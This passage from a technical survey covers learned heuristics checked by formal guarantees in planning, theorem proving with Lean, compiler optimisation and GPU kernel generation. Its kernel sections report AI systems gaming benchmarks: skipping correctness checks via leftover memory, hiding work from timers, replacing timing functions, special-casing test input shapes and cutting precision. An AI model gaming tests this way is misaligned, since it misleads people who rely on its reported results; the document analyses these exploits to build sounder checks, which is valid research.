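- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every such action.

An action can lower the estimate by no more than the action costs, so over any plan the estimate falls by at most the plan's total cost. Since the estimate is zero at the end of the plan, the estimate at the start can't be higher than the plan's cost.

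For the lift domain, the model proved this for h = 2W + R + F. W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number aboard, and F is the number of other floors where the lift still has to pick someone up or let someone out. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, and each passenger aboard needs one. Suppose the lift is on floor 3, one passenger wants to go from floor 1 to floor 2, and another wants to go from 2 to 1. Then h = 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The true cost is 7, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice.

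A heuristic that always returns zero is also admissible, so a proof of admissibility is little evidence that a heuristic is useful. LeanPlan therefore accepts a heuristic only if it also outperforms Scorpion, a leading planner for finding optimal plans, on the training tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted heuristic in all 13 domains tested, at an average cost of $17.30 per domain. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks and Scorpion solved 272. More than half of the difference came from a domain in which a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. The model had proved a test for dead ends that detects when too few spanners remain within reach. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in five of the other domains.

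The proofs rely on assumptions about the tasks, for instance that no block has two others resting directly on it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if one fails. It rejected three test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved, so a system with Scorpion as its fallback would have lost nothing on them. The checks also exposed an error in the competition's training data, where a tile was marked as free although a robot was on it. Pereira and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the formal description of a task. A provably optimal plan can still be dangerous if the description leaves out a hazard.

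### A small kernel that decides what counts as a proof

LeanPlan can rely on proofs written by a language model because a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks them. The idea goes back to LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner and collaborators developed at Stanford and Edinburgh in the early 1970s. In LCF, theorems are a special type of data that only a fixed set of functions can create. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one could take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return "B". Users can write search programs of any complexity on top of these functions. A faulty search program may crash or run forever, but it cannot create a false theorem if the fixed functions are correct. In Lean, the search programs, called tactics, instead build a complete proof as a piece of data, which the kernel then checks.

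*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network guides this process. The network takes the current state of a proof and suggests tactics as text. Lean runs each tactic, and the system throws away those that fail. The network also estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses these estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend. As in planning, a bad estimate can delay a proof or make it longer, but can't make it wrong.

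While searching, AlphaProof temporarily fills unfinished parts of a proof with a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of anything. Every finished proof is therefore run separately through the standard Lean program and checked for any axioms beyond three commonly accepted ones. This check would catch a leftover placeholder, because Lean would list it as an additional axiom.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of computing. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

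The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives, so it cannot detect that the statement mistranslates the intended question. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a faulty translation of the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The translation assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number meets both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts its proof.

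Language models often make mistakes when translating problems into formal statements. Hubert and colleagues used one to turn about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for training. Just before the 2024 Olympiad, its first attempt was correct for 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems, but for only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. The errors did little harm in training, because the system could still practise on mistranslated problems. Experts translated the contest problems by hand.

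Kernels can also have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed on 22 July, that a malicious program could use to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Lean fixed another bug that also got past the tool its developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A separately written checker did not have this second bug, but it had recently had a different one, and a single proof could have exploited both. A network rewarded for every accepted proof may learn to exploit such bugs, which human mathematicians rarely try to do.

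### Finishing in time

No heuristic, learned or hand-written, can guarantee that a search will finish in time. Some statements in a logic as expressive as Lean's have neither a proof nor a disproof, so a search for either would never end. Searches for plans and integer solutions normally end, but they may take too long to be useful.

Accurately imitating a good branching rule in testing doesn't guarantee a fast search either. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (Cheng and Basu, 2026) considers a model that predicts strong branching's scores with an error of at most ε for every candidate at every step. However small ε is, the paper constructs problems of any size n on which strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 subproblems and the model needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 30, that is 61 subproblems against more than two billion. When two candidates have almost equal scores,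 a tiny error can reverse the choice, and the extra work doubles at each level of the search. Cheng and Basu stress that these worst cases don't contradict the speed-ups measured on real families of problems.

Methods differ in what they give users when time runs out. Branch and bound can usually report its best solution so far and the most that solution could fall short of optimal, such as 2%. AlphaProof produced no usable result for the two combinatorics problems it failed to solve. Shields for control systems have a similar limit, since they can keep a robot out of danger even if it never reaches its destination.

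Running the default search alongside the learned one limits the slowdown, as it does in a solver portfolio. Here the limit is about twice the default's time. But the default may also be too slow. In Bayramoğlu and colleagues' tests, 35 of the 100 large set-covering runs with SCIP's default rule were unfinished after an hour.

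## Compilers that choose among optimisations preserving a program's meaning

A compiler that makes poor choices still produces a working program, though a larger or slower one, whereas a search that runs out of time may return nothing.

LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, first translates source code into an intermediate representation, a simple language that doesn't depend on any particular processor. Components called passes then rewrite it in sequence. One pass might delete calculations whose results are never used, and another might replace 3 × 4 with 12. Before changing anything, a pass has to establish logically that the change preserves the program's meaning. Deciding whether the change is worth making takes judgement, and compilers usually rely on hand-written heuristics that engineers have tuned for years.

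### Inlining with a neural network

Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the called function's code. This saves the instructions needed to make the call, and later compiler passes can often simplify the copy, for instance when the caller always supplies the same number. But every copy takes up space. The compiler chooses whether to inline each call, and the program computes the same results either way.

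Good inlining decisions are hard to find because they depend on each other. Suppose a function takes up 60 bytes, and each inlined copy adds 25 bytes to its caller after simplification. If only one place calls the function, inlining that call saves 35 bytes, because the compiler can then delete the original. If two places call it, inlining only one adds 25 bytes, because the other call still needs the original. Inlining both adds 50 bytes and removes 60, which saves 10. A program with 1,000 calls has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of decisions, and finding the best one is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as SAT.

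Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, describe how they trained a neural network to make this decision in LLVM, with the aim of producing small programs. They set the task up as follows:

- The state is the call under consideration together with the program's call graph, which records which functions call which. Processing the whole graph at every decision would take too long, so the network receives 11 numbers instead, such as how many calls the function receives and how many of the call's arguments are constants.
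- The action is 1 (inline) or 0 (don't).
- The reward for inlining is the size of the caller before, minus its size after, plus the size of the called function if the compiler can now delete it. The reward for not inlining is 0.

In the example with two calls, the rewards are −25 and then −25 + 60 = 35, for a total of 10. In practice, LLVM can't measure these sizes while inlining, because it produces machine code only later. Trofin and colleagues therefore trained on the total saving, R, which they could measure once LLVM had compiled a file.

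They first trained the network to imitate LLVM's own heuristic. Then they repeatedly compiled a sample of n files, with some randomness in the decisions, and adjusted the network's weights θ by

Δθ = (α/n) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s, Bᵢ is the saving the hand-written heuristic achieves on file i, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The update makes the decisions in a compilation more likely if that compilation saves more than the heuristic, and less likely if it saves less. The researchers used a refinement of this method called proximal policy optimisation. They also tried evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that work best.

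Engineers finish training the network before release, then freeze it, translate it into ordinary machine code and build it into the compiler. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which developers rely on when they recompile only the parts of a program that have changed. The network lengthened compilation by about 1%. Trofin and colleagues compared it with -Oz, the LLVM setting that aims for the smallest code. On the Google search application used for training, the network reduced code size by 4.95% relative to -Oz, and a deeper network trained for longer with evolution strategies reduced it by 5.94%. The largest reduction on any program was about 7%. Four months later, after changes to both the programs and the compiler, the networks still produced smaller code than -Oz, though the difference had sometimes shrunk.

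Their rule for keeping the compiler correct was that "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The code that carries out the inlining is unchanged. LLVM also handles calls that it can't legally inline, and programmers' own instructions about inlining, without using the network. The guarantee φ is that the compiled program computes what the source code specifies, and no output from the network can violate φ if the rest of the compiler is correct.

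A correct program can still be unacceptable. If the network chose to inline too many calls, the program could grow so much that later passes would take far too long to process it. Trofin and colleagues therefore put a hard limit on how much a file's instruction count may grow, much like the limit on comparisons that made insertion sort an acceptable option. Engineers can also return a single file to the old heuristic if a bad decision holds up a release.

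In other parts of the compiler, most conceivable answers would be wrong. A processor holds the values it is working on in a small number of registers, and the compiler has to decide which value goes in which register. Two values that the program needs at the same time can't share one. In *RL4REAL*, VenkataKeerthy, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a model for this task and offered it only the legal registers for each value, meaning those of the right type that don't overlap with a register already holding a value needed at the same time. When no legal register remains, the value goes into main memory, which is slower but always possible, so there is always an acceptable option.

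Google began using MLGO in Fuchsia, an operating system for Google Assistant devices, around 2020 and in Chrome on Android in mid-2022, according to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*. Google also adopted it in 2022 for cloud machines whose start-up software must fit in a fixed space, and began using a separate model for register allocation in Search and other services. *Magellan*, a 2025 talk to LLVM's developers by Chen, Novikov and colleagues, listed mobile Chrome, Fuchsia and the Google Search app for Android as current uses of the inlining network. The network was about two years old, and the speakers had not retrained it for their comparisons.

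In a paper also called *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the inlining heuristic as ordinary C++ code instead of training a neural network. An automated loop built each version into LLVM, measured the size of the resulting programs and prompted the model for improvements. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the best version reduced size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. That version has 143 lines of code and LLVM's hand-written heuristic has 2,115, though the latter also has to serve other goals.

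LLVM checks that inlining is legal before it runs the new heuristic, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the compiler's output is correct with any heuristic that builds successfully. As with the planning heuristics that language models wrote, this is true only if the heuristic does nothing except return its answer. Someone has to confirm that its code never alters the program it examines, which is practical because the code is only 143 lines long.

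### Choosing the order of passes

A model can choose which passes to run and in what order, rather than making one decision inside a pass. The order matters because one pass can create or destroy opportunities for another. For example, LLVM can unroll a loop by writing out its body several times, but doing so early may prevent a later pass from handling several items with one instruction. Compilers normally run a fixed sequence, such as the one -Oz selects. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, so does any sequence of passes, and the model can choose any of these sequences.

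*Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to choose a list of optimisation passes for a compiler. It could choose from 122 passes and six standard settings, including -Oz. Typical lists had up to nine entries, which gives about 10¹⁸ possibilities. To create training examples, the researchers compiled each of a million functions an average of 37,424 times and recorded the best list they found, which took 9,016 days of processor time. Given a new function, the trained model outputs a list of passes, which the compiler then applies.

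On 100,000 new functions, the model's lists improved on -Oz by 3.01% overall, measured by instruction count in the intermediate representation. The model chose -Oz for 94,279 of the functions. Of the other 5,721, its lists made 4,136 smaller and 526 larger than -Oz did, and left 1,059 the same size.

There is a simple way to get rid of those 526 regressions. Whenever the model picks something other than -Oz, the system compiles the function with -Oz as well and keeps the smaller result. This takes 5,721 extra compilations and raises the improvement to 3.52%. It made even more difference to two earlier learned methods, which were worse than -Oz without it:

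| Method | Functions made smaller | Functions made larger | Overall improvement | Improvement with -Oz as a second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPhase | 1,558 | 8,400 | −3.85% | 1.02% |
| Coreset-NVP | 3,985 | 6,072 | −1.88% | 2.55% |
| Language model | 4,136 | 526 | 3.01% | 3.52% |

AutoPhase enlarged more than five times as many functions as it shrank, but it became useful once the system could discard its bad choices. This works because the compiler can count instructions quickly without running the program. SATzilla can't check its choices this way, because the only way to find out how long another solver would have taken is to run it. Comparing the speed of two versions of a program is also harder, because it requires running both on realistic inputs. The protection covers only the quantity that the system compares. Instruction count is an imperfect substitute for the size of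 the finished file, so a function with fewer instructions could still take up more space.

The researchers also had the model write the optimised code itself, because practice at this made it better at choosing passes. On the same 100,000 functions, this code compiled in 90.3% of cases and matched the compiler's output character for character in 68.4%. Another 21.9% compiled but differed from the compiler's version, and the researchers had no general way to tell which of these were correct.

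Some of the model's own rewrites were incorrect. One function increased a counter i until i × i was at least as large as an input y, and then returned 2. The model deleted the loop, since the answer is 2 whenever the loop ends. But Cummins and colleagues point out that the loop never ends for the largest possible y, so deleting it changes what the program does. In another case, the model correctly identified a calculation that could be done in advance but got the arithmetic wrong. If the same model only chose a list of optimisations for the compiler to apply, similar mistakes could at worst leave the function too large.

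The experiment is several years old, and the model was impractical even then. The model took about a hundred times as long to write a list as the compiler took to apply it, and it could read only short functions.

### Bugs that unusual choices expose

The guarantee depends on every pass being correct, and passes have bugs. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing (2025)* gives an example in which LLVM inlines one function into another. The inlining is legal and correct, but it produces code that triggers a bug in a later pass. That pass simplifies the code incorrectly, and the compiled program returns 143 instead of 0.

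Heavy use of the standard sequences tends to expose the bugs they trigger. A chooser that tries new sequences loses this protection, and automated testing doesn't fully replace it. In *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*, Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025) ran a leading tool that generates test programs and feeds them through a standard LLVM sequence. After four hours, 47.5% of the optimisation passes were entirely untested. Some passes weren't in the sequence, and others never received the kind of code they apply to. When the researchers tested passes individually with their own tool, they reached all 37 optimisations they had sampled, while testing through the standard sequence missed 12.

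Cummins, Seeker and colleagues at Meta measured how often unusual lists of compiler passes fail (*Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, 2024). They used random search to find the list that made each of several million programs smallest. They excluded passes that don't preserve meaning, so in theory every list was safe. They then applied each winning list to 164 small programs that came with their own tests. Of 1,704,443 distinct lists, 167,971 (9.85%) caused an error during compilation or when the programs ran.

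The total includes lists that crash the compiler, which a user would notice at once. Lists that silently produce wrong programs are more dangerous, and a search for small programs may favour them, because a pass that wrongly deletes necessary code also makes a program smaller. Keeping -Oz as a second option doesn't help, because the system compares only sizes and would keep the broken program.

Nor does passing the tests turn a list into a checked option, since it could still fail on another program.

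Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021) describe two other precautions in *CompilerGym*, a toolkit for training models to choose optimisations. The toolkit replays sequences of optimisations to check that they give the same result. This exposed an LLVM pass that sorted parts of a program by memory address, which can change from run to run, so the same choice could produce different output. The developers removed the pass from the option set. The toolkit also uses differential testing, which means compiling a program in different ways, running each version on the same inputs and comparing the results. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) notes that comparing compilers this way can't detect a bug that they all share.

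Translation validation is stricter. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the output means the same as the input, much as a proof checker verifies a SAT solver's answer. If it finds no proof, the compiler can keep the version it had before the change. As long as the validator is sound, a faulty pass can then lose an optimisation but cannot change the program's meaning. Some correct optimisations will fail the check, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

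### Correct programs that leak secrets

Even a compiler without bugs can make a program unsafe. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, study optimisations that preserve what a program computes but remove protections that its author put in. Their best-known example involves code like this:

```
sign(message) {
    key = read_secret_key();
    result = compute(message, key);
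    key = 0;
    return result;
}
```

The fourth line overwrites the key so that it doesn't stay in memory, where an attacker might find it through a weakness elsewhere in the program. But nothing reads `key` after that line, so setting it to zero doesn't affect the result. Dead store elimination, a standard optimisation, deletes such lines to save time. Researchers have formally proved this optimisation correct. The proofs are sound, but they show only that the program computes the same function, not that it leaves memory in the same condition.

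Inlining can cause a similar problem. Each running function has its own area of memory, and inlining merges the called function's area with its caller's. Suppose a carefully audited function handles a password, and its caller doesn't need the same care. After inlining, the password may stay in memory for as long as the caller runs. Inlining and not inlining both satisfy φ, but only not inlining may be acceptable for this call. MLGO's network can't take this into account, since its 11 input numbers don't include whether the data is secret. A programmer can forbid inlining of the function, and LLVM will then leave it separate without running the network, but the programmer has to foresee the problem.

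D'Silva and colleagues don't regard these optimisations as bugs, because the rules of a programming language usually don't cover how a program uses memory or how long it takes to run. Turning off all optimisation would avoid many of the problems but can make programs five times slower.

Running time matters because an attacker who can measure it precisely may be able to work out a secret key. Authors of cryptographic software therefore write constant-time code, in which the secret affects neither which instructions run nor which memory addresses they use. Suppose a program has to select x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An ordinary "if" statement would run different instructions in the two cases. The constant-time version first turns the bit into a mask, which consists entirely of ones or entirely of zeros, and then computes

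(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

The formula gives x when the mask is all ones and y when it is all zeros, and the processor carries out the same steps either way. But a compiler may recognise that the formula is equivalent to an "if" and replace it with one.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often this happens. They compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of LLVM and of GCC, another common compiler. They ran the compiled code with different secret keys and compared the instructions it ran and the memory addresses it used. After filtering out leaks that were already in the source code, they examined 5,716 compiled libraries. In 7.5% of them, the secret affected which instructions ran, and in 6.4% it affected which addresses the code used. HACL* was among the affected libraries, even though its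 source code has been formally proved free of such leaks. Not every leak lets an attacker recover a key, but the method can miss leaks.

Newer compilers tended to cause more problems, probably because they optimise more aggressively. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced the leaks to particular optimisations and found that these interact. In one library's code for RSA encryption, three separate LLVM optimisations could each introduce a leak, so turning off one or two of them wasn't enough. In the same library's code for digital signatures, unrolling a loop led later passes to restore the constant-time pattern. Turning off both unrolling and the first optimisation that caused a leak produced another leak. A model that chooses passes for size or speed could therefore introduce or remove such leaks by accident, and neither its reward nor a comparison of the program's outputs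 would reveal the change.

Geimer and Maurice suggest reducing the compiler's set of options by turning off the harmful optimisations, using three settings for LLVM and three for GCC. In their tests, this removed every leak that the compilers had added to code written to run in constant time. It slowed one library by an average of 3.3% with LLVM and 0.43% with GCC, differences small enough to be measurement noise. They tested the settings only on common 64-bit PC processors. Schneider and colleagues found more leaks on less widely used types of processor, and other harmful optimisations may exist.

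A more thorough solution is to make secrecy part of φ. Researchers have extended CompCert, a formally verified compiler, with a proof that it keeps constant-time code constant-time. According to Geimer and Maurice, few projects use such compilers because they support fewer processors and perform worse than GCC and LLVM.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes an instruction that the security company has written for LLVM. Programmers can use it to mark a selection between two values that must stay constant-time, so that the compiler won't turn it into a branch. A similar proposal from 2018 never became part of LLVM. The new one was still under review in May 2026, when an automated test report, LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026), recorded 88,045 tests passed and one failed, which was the test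 of the new instruction.

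## Language models that choose loop transformations and models that write the code

The models that make inlining decisions and choose pass lists mostly aim to make programs small. General-purpose language models can also help make programs fast. Numerical code, such as physics simulations and neural networks, is a common target because it spends most of its time in a few loops. A model can choose changes to a loop for a compiler to check and apply, or it can write the faster code itself, in which case someone has to check whether the new code is correct.

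### When a loop may run in a different order

Each repetition of a loop is an iteration. Many optimisations run the iterations in another order, or several at once on different processors. This loop allows that:

```
for (i = 1; i <= 4; i++)
    a[i] = b[i] + 1;
```

Each iteration writes its own element of `a` and reads an element of `b` that no iteration changes. The next loop has to run in order:

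```
for (i = 1; i <= 4; i++)
    a[i] = a[i-1] + 1;
```

If `a` starts as five zeros, running the loop forwards produces 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Running it backwards produces 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, because each iteration reads the neighbouring element before that element has changed.

Compilers tell the two loops apart by dependence analysis. Iteration t depends on an earlier iteration s if both use the same place in memory and at least one of them writes to it. A transformation gives each iteration a new position in time, T, and is legal if

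T(s) < T(t) whenever t depends on s.

In the first loop no iteration depends on another, so every order is legal. In the second, iteration i + 1 depends on iteration i. Running it backwards means T(i) = −i, and the rule then requires −i < −(i + 1), which is false for every i. The compiler works this out by algebra without running the loop, so the result holds for any length and any starting values. If the compiler can't tell which array elements a loop uses, for instance because their positions come from another array, a sound analysis has to assume a dependence, so it will reject some harmless changes.

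### A model that proposes and a compiler that checks

*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes ComPilot, a system in which an ordinary language model proposes combinations of nine loop transformations. Interchange swaps an inner and an outer loop, for example so that the program reads a table row by row, in the order it is stored in memory. Tiling divides the work into blocks small enough for their data to stay in fast memory. Parallelisation spreads iterations over several processors.

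ComPilot first sends the model the loops, with neutral variable names, and their current running time. The model replies with a proposal, such as tiling two of the loops in blocks of 32 by 32. A simple filter removes malformed proposals, and a research compiler called Tiramisu uses dependence analysis to check whether the rest are legal. Tiramisu applies the legal ones and runs the new program. ComPilot reports the result to the model, for instance that the change was illegal or made the program 1.83 times as fast, and the model makes another proposal. ComPilot finally keeps the fastest version it has measured. The legal proposals are checked options, and the guarantee φ is that the new program computes what the original did.

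The researchers tested ComPilot on PolyBench, a collection of 30 numerical programs with five data sizes each, for a total of 150 instances. They ran it 40 times on each instance with Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and allowed 30 proposals per run. A typical single run made the programs 2.66 times as fast (geometric mean), and the best of five runs made them 3.54 times as fast. But in a single run, half of the instances gained 24% or less, while one program on its largest data size became 339 times as fast, mainly by spreading its loops over 48 threads.

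Those figures compare ComPilot with unoptimised code. ComPilot's best of five runs produced code 2.94 times as fast as that of Pluto, an established loop optimiser that uses no learning. Much of that lead came from programs that Pluto slowed down, which sometimes happens because it never measures its results. If Pluto's users kept the original program in those cases, ComPilot's code would be only 1.78 times as fast. On the largest data size, Pluto's code was faster than ComPilot's.

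Only 36.1% of the model's proposals ran, while 31.4% were malformed and 32.5% were illegal. These failures added time to the process, which took about nine minutes per instance in total, but they could not corrupt the result. For three programs with complicated dependences, fewer than 5% of proposals ran, and ComPilot achieved almost nothing.

Merouani and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite the C code directly. They accepted a version if its output matched the original's on PolyBench's standard input, but 17.9% of the accepted versions gave wrong output when run on random input. The random test used only one set of values, so the true share may be higher. Rewriting the code directly was also 14% to 16% less successful at speeding programs up, and used about 5.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The speed comparison may not hold for newer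 models, which write much better code.

### Kernels that pass the tests without doing the work

Much of the work on model-written code concerns kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The task is usually to take a reference version written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and compute the same thing faster in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such tasks, runs each new kernel and its reference on random inputs, compares the outputs and measures the speed.

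In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels. It discarded kernels that failed a correctness check and used the fastest of the rest as examples for the next round. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of the 250 tasks, some of them more than 50 times as fast, and released over 17,000 kernels that they described as verified. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that outsiders could not reproduce the speedups and that the company apologised within days. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

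*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, explains a flaw of this kind in KernelBench. The evaluation program ran the reference first, which left the correct answer in a block of memory that the new kernel then received for its own output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass because the rest was already there. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that one common exploit was a kernel that did nothing.

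Sakana's researchers later re-examined KernelBench in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and found fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. When they left out the tasks with loopholes, their system's average speedup on the benchmark's easier levels fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. They built a new benchmark with more varied inputs and added language models that check kernels for errors before they run on the hardware. Those models were right 73% to 82% of the time, so they can save testing time but can't guarantee that a kernel is correct.

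The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab made the tasks larger, offered more varied random inputs and published a way to recognise impossibly fast results. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 processor can do at most 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so no kernel that performs them all can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after each repair and are often harder to detect.

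Later work supports the warning. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning moved work to a queue that the timer did not measure, and stored results for reuse. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 replaced functions such as the one that reports elapsed time.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that needs no access to the timer or to old memory. The task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs all lay between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the dimensions used in the test, and computed ReLU properly otherwise. The kernel passed, with a measured speedup of 374 times. Testing it on inputs with other dimensions wouldn't have exposed the shortcut.

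The researchers added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. To make the comparison fairer, they also let PyTorch use a faster hardware mode that most users can switch on. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the fall came from PyTorch's faster mode, though the hidden tests alone affected 11.6% of problems. An audit of 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch found four more that exploited the tests.

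### Why more search makes weak tests worse

A test suite accepts every correct kernel and also some wrong ones. The wrong kernels that pass are often the fastest because they skip work. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is wrong but passes the tests and runs faster than every correct one. A search that keeps the fastest passing kernel ends with a wrong one about 1% of the time with 10 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000. Training a model to write the fastest kernels that pass has a similar effect, because it makes wrong kernels that pass more common among later candidates.

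If the check is sound, the fastest accepted candidate is correct no matter how many the system tries, so more search can only improve the speed. This depends on the checking software having no bugs, because a search for speed could find them too, as random search over LLVM pass lists did. ComPilot's model also has less to exploit, because it can only name transformations and can't, for instance, change the timer.

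The experiment by Merouani and colleagues does not show this selection effect. Of the rewritten programs that ran faster than the original, 17.6% were wrong, about the same share as among all the rewrites that passed. Each run had only 25 attempts, so most of the wrong programs were probably ordinary mistakes.

### Speedups outside the menu

*The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in compilers, notes that a model choosing from a fixed list makes valid choices but can't discover an optimisation that isn't on the list. Because of this limit, ComPilot lost on a few programs to Pluto, which has a richer set of transformations.

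Some of the most valuable optimisations change the algorithm. Softmax, a step in every large language model, turns numbers x₁ to xₙ into shares that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The obvious program computes all the exponentials, adds them up and divides. A better one reads the numbers one at a time, keeping the largest so far, m, and a running sum, d. When a number v arrives and the maximum becomes m′, it updates the sum to

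d × exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′)

Reordering the original loop can't produce this program, because the program computes quantities that the original never does. It is the basis of FlashAttention, a human-designed method for computing attention, the step that relates the words of a text to each other. *KernelBench-Verified* credits FlashAttention with making this step two to four times as fast. Compiler developers can add such a method to a menu only after someone has invented it.

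Models can find large improvements too. Stanford researchers had language models improve a kernel over 13 rounds. The kernel performs convolution, a basic operation in image recognition, and the final version ran at 179.9% of PyTorch's speed. Even under the stricter tests of *KernelBench-Verified*, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of problems.

### Proving that generated code is equivalent

A system can let a model write code freely and still offer a guarantee if it accepts only programs that it has proved equivalent to the original. Alive2, a translation validator for LLVM, tries to prove this equivalence for every input on which the original is defined. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) used it on loops that a language model had rewritten to process several items per instruction. Of 149 programs, 125 passed tests that compared outputs, but Alive2 showed that 37 of those were wrong.

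Alive2 checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations and can run out of time on long or complicated code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) instead has a language model write Lean proofs, which can cover every iteration of a loop.

Kernels are harder to check because thousands of threads run at once. If one thread reads a memory cell while another writes to it, the result can depend on which happens first. Such a data race may never show up in tests. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers. This yields a formula for each output, and Volta decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. It also reports any race it finds. If it finds none, a theorem guarantees that every possible timing of the threads gives the same formula,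 so one run is enough. Volta proved the two softmax programs equivalent, and took about 46 seconds to do the same for the Stanford convolution kernel. It rejected three kernels from a well-known Nvidia tutorial because of races.

Volta requires fixed data sizes. A kernel divides its output into blocks, and Volta checks only the first, assuming that the others behave the same way. A kernel that computed the first block correctly and skipped the rest would pass, and a search for faster kernels could find one like this. Checking every block would prevent this but could take a very long time.

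In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have language models write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference. As with LeanPlan's heuristics, a bad proof fails and does no harm. In the best results, GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 simple kernels correct and Opus 5.5 proved all five complex ones, using an average of 107 million input tokens for each. When the researchers planted one error in each of 42 kernels, LARK rejected them all. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software and rejected the tenth for a race. The race was harmless because the thread discarded the value it read, but LARK forbids all races, and rejecting a kernel only means keeping the slower one.

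The theorem depends on a model of the processor and a formal version of the PyTorch reference. An AI agent wrote the formal version, and tests are the main evidence that it is correct. LARK also can't detect a kernel that writes outside the memory it was given.

Both Volta and LARK treat numbers as exact, whereas processors round them and can't store very large ones. For example, exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) are equal in ordinary mathematics but can give different results on a processor. For x = 100, exp(x) is about 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The processor replaces it with infinity, so the first formula becomes infinity divided by infinity and gives an error value. The second correctly gives 1. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) found faults in generated kernels that had been missed both by tests and by proofs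 that treat numbers as exact. Their system proves that two programs agree in 32-bit arithmetic, for a limited range of CUDA code.

That standard rules out many good kernels. Driscoll and colleagues point out that most optimisations add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so an optimised kernel almost never matches its reference in every digit. A practical guarantee would have to bound the error. LARK leaves that to tests, and Volta treats conversion between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers as if it changed nothing. A kernel could therefore do its arithmetic in 16 bits to save time, convert the result back and still count as equivalent. This was the most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, with 259 submissions.

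## Databases that choose among query plans returning the same answer

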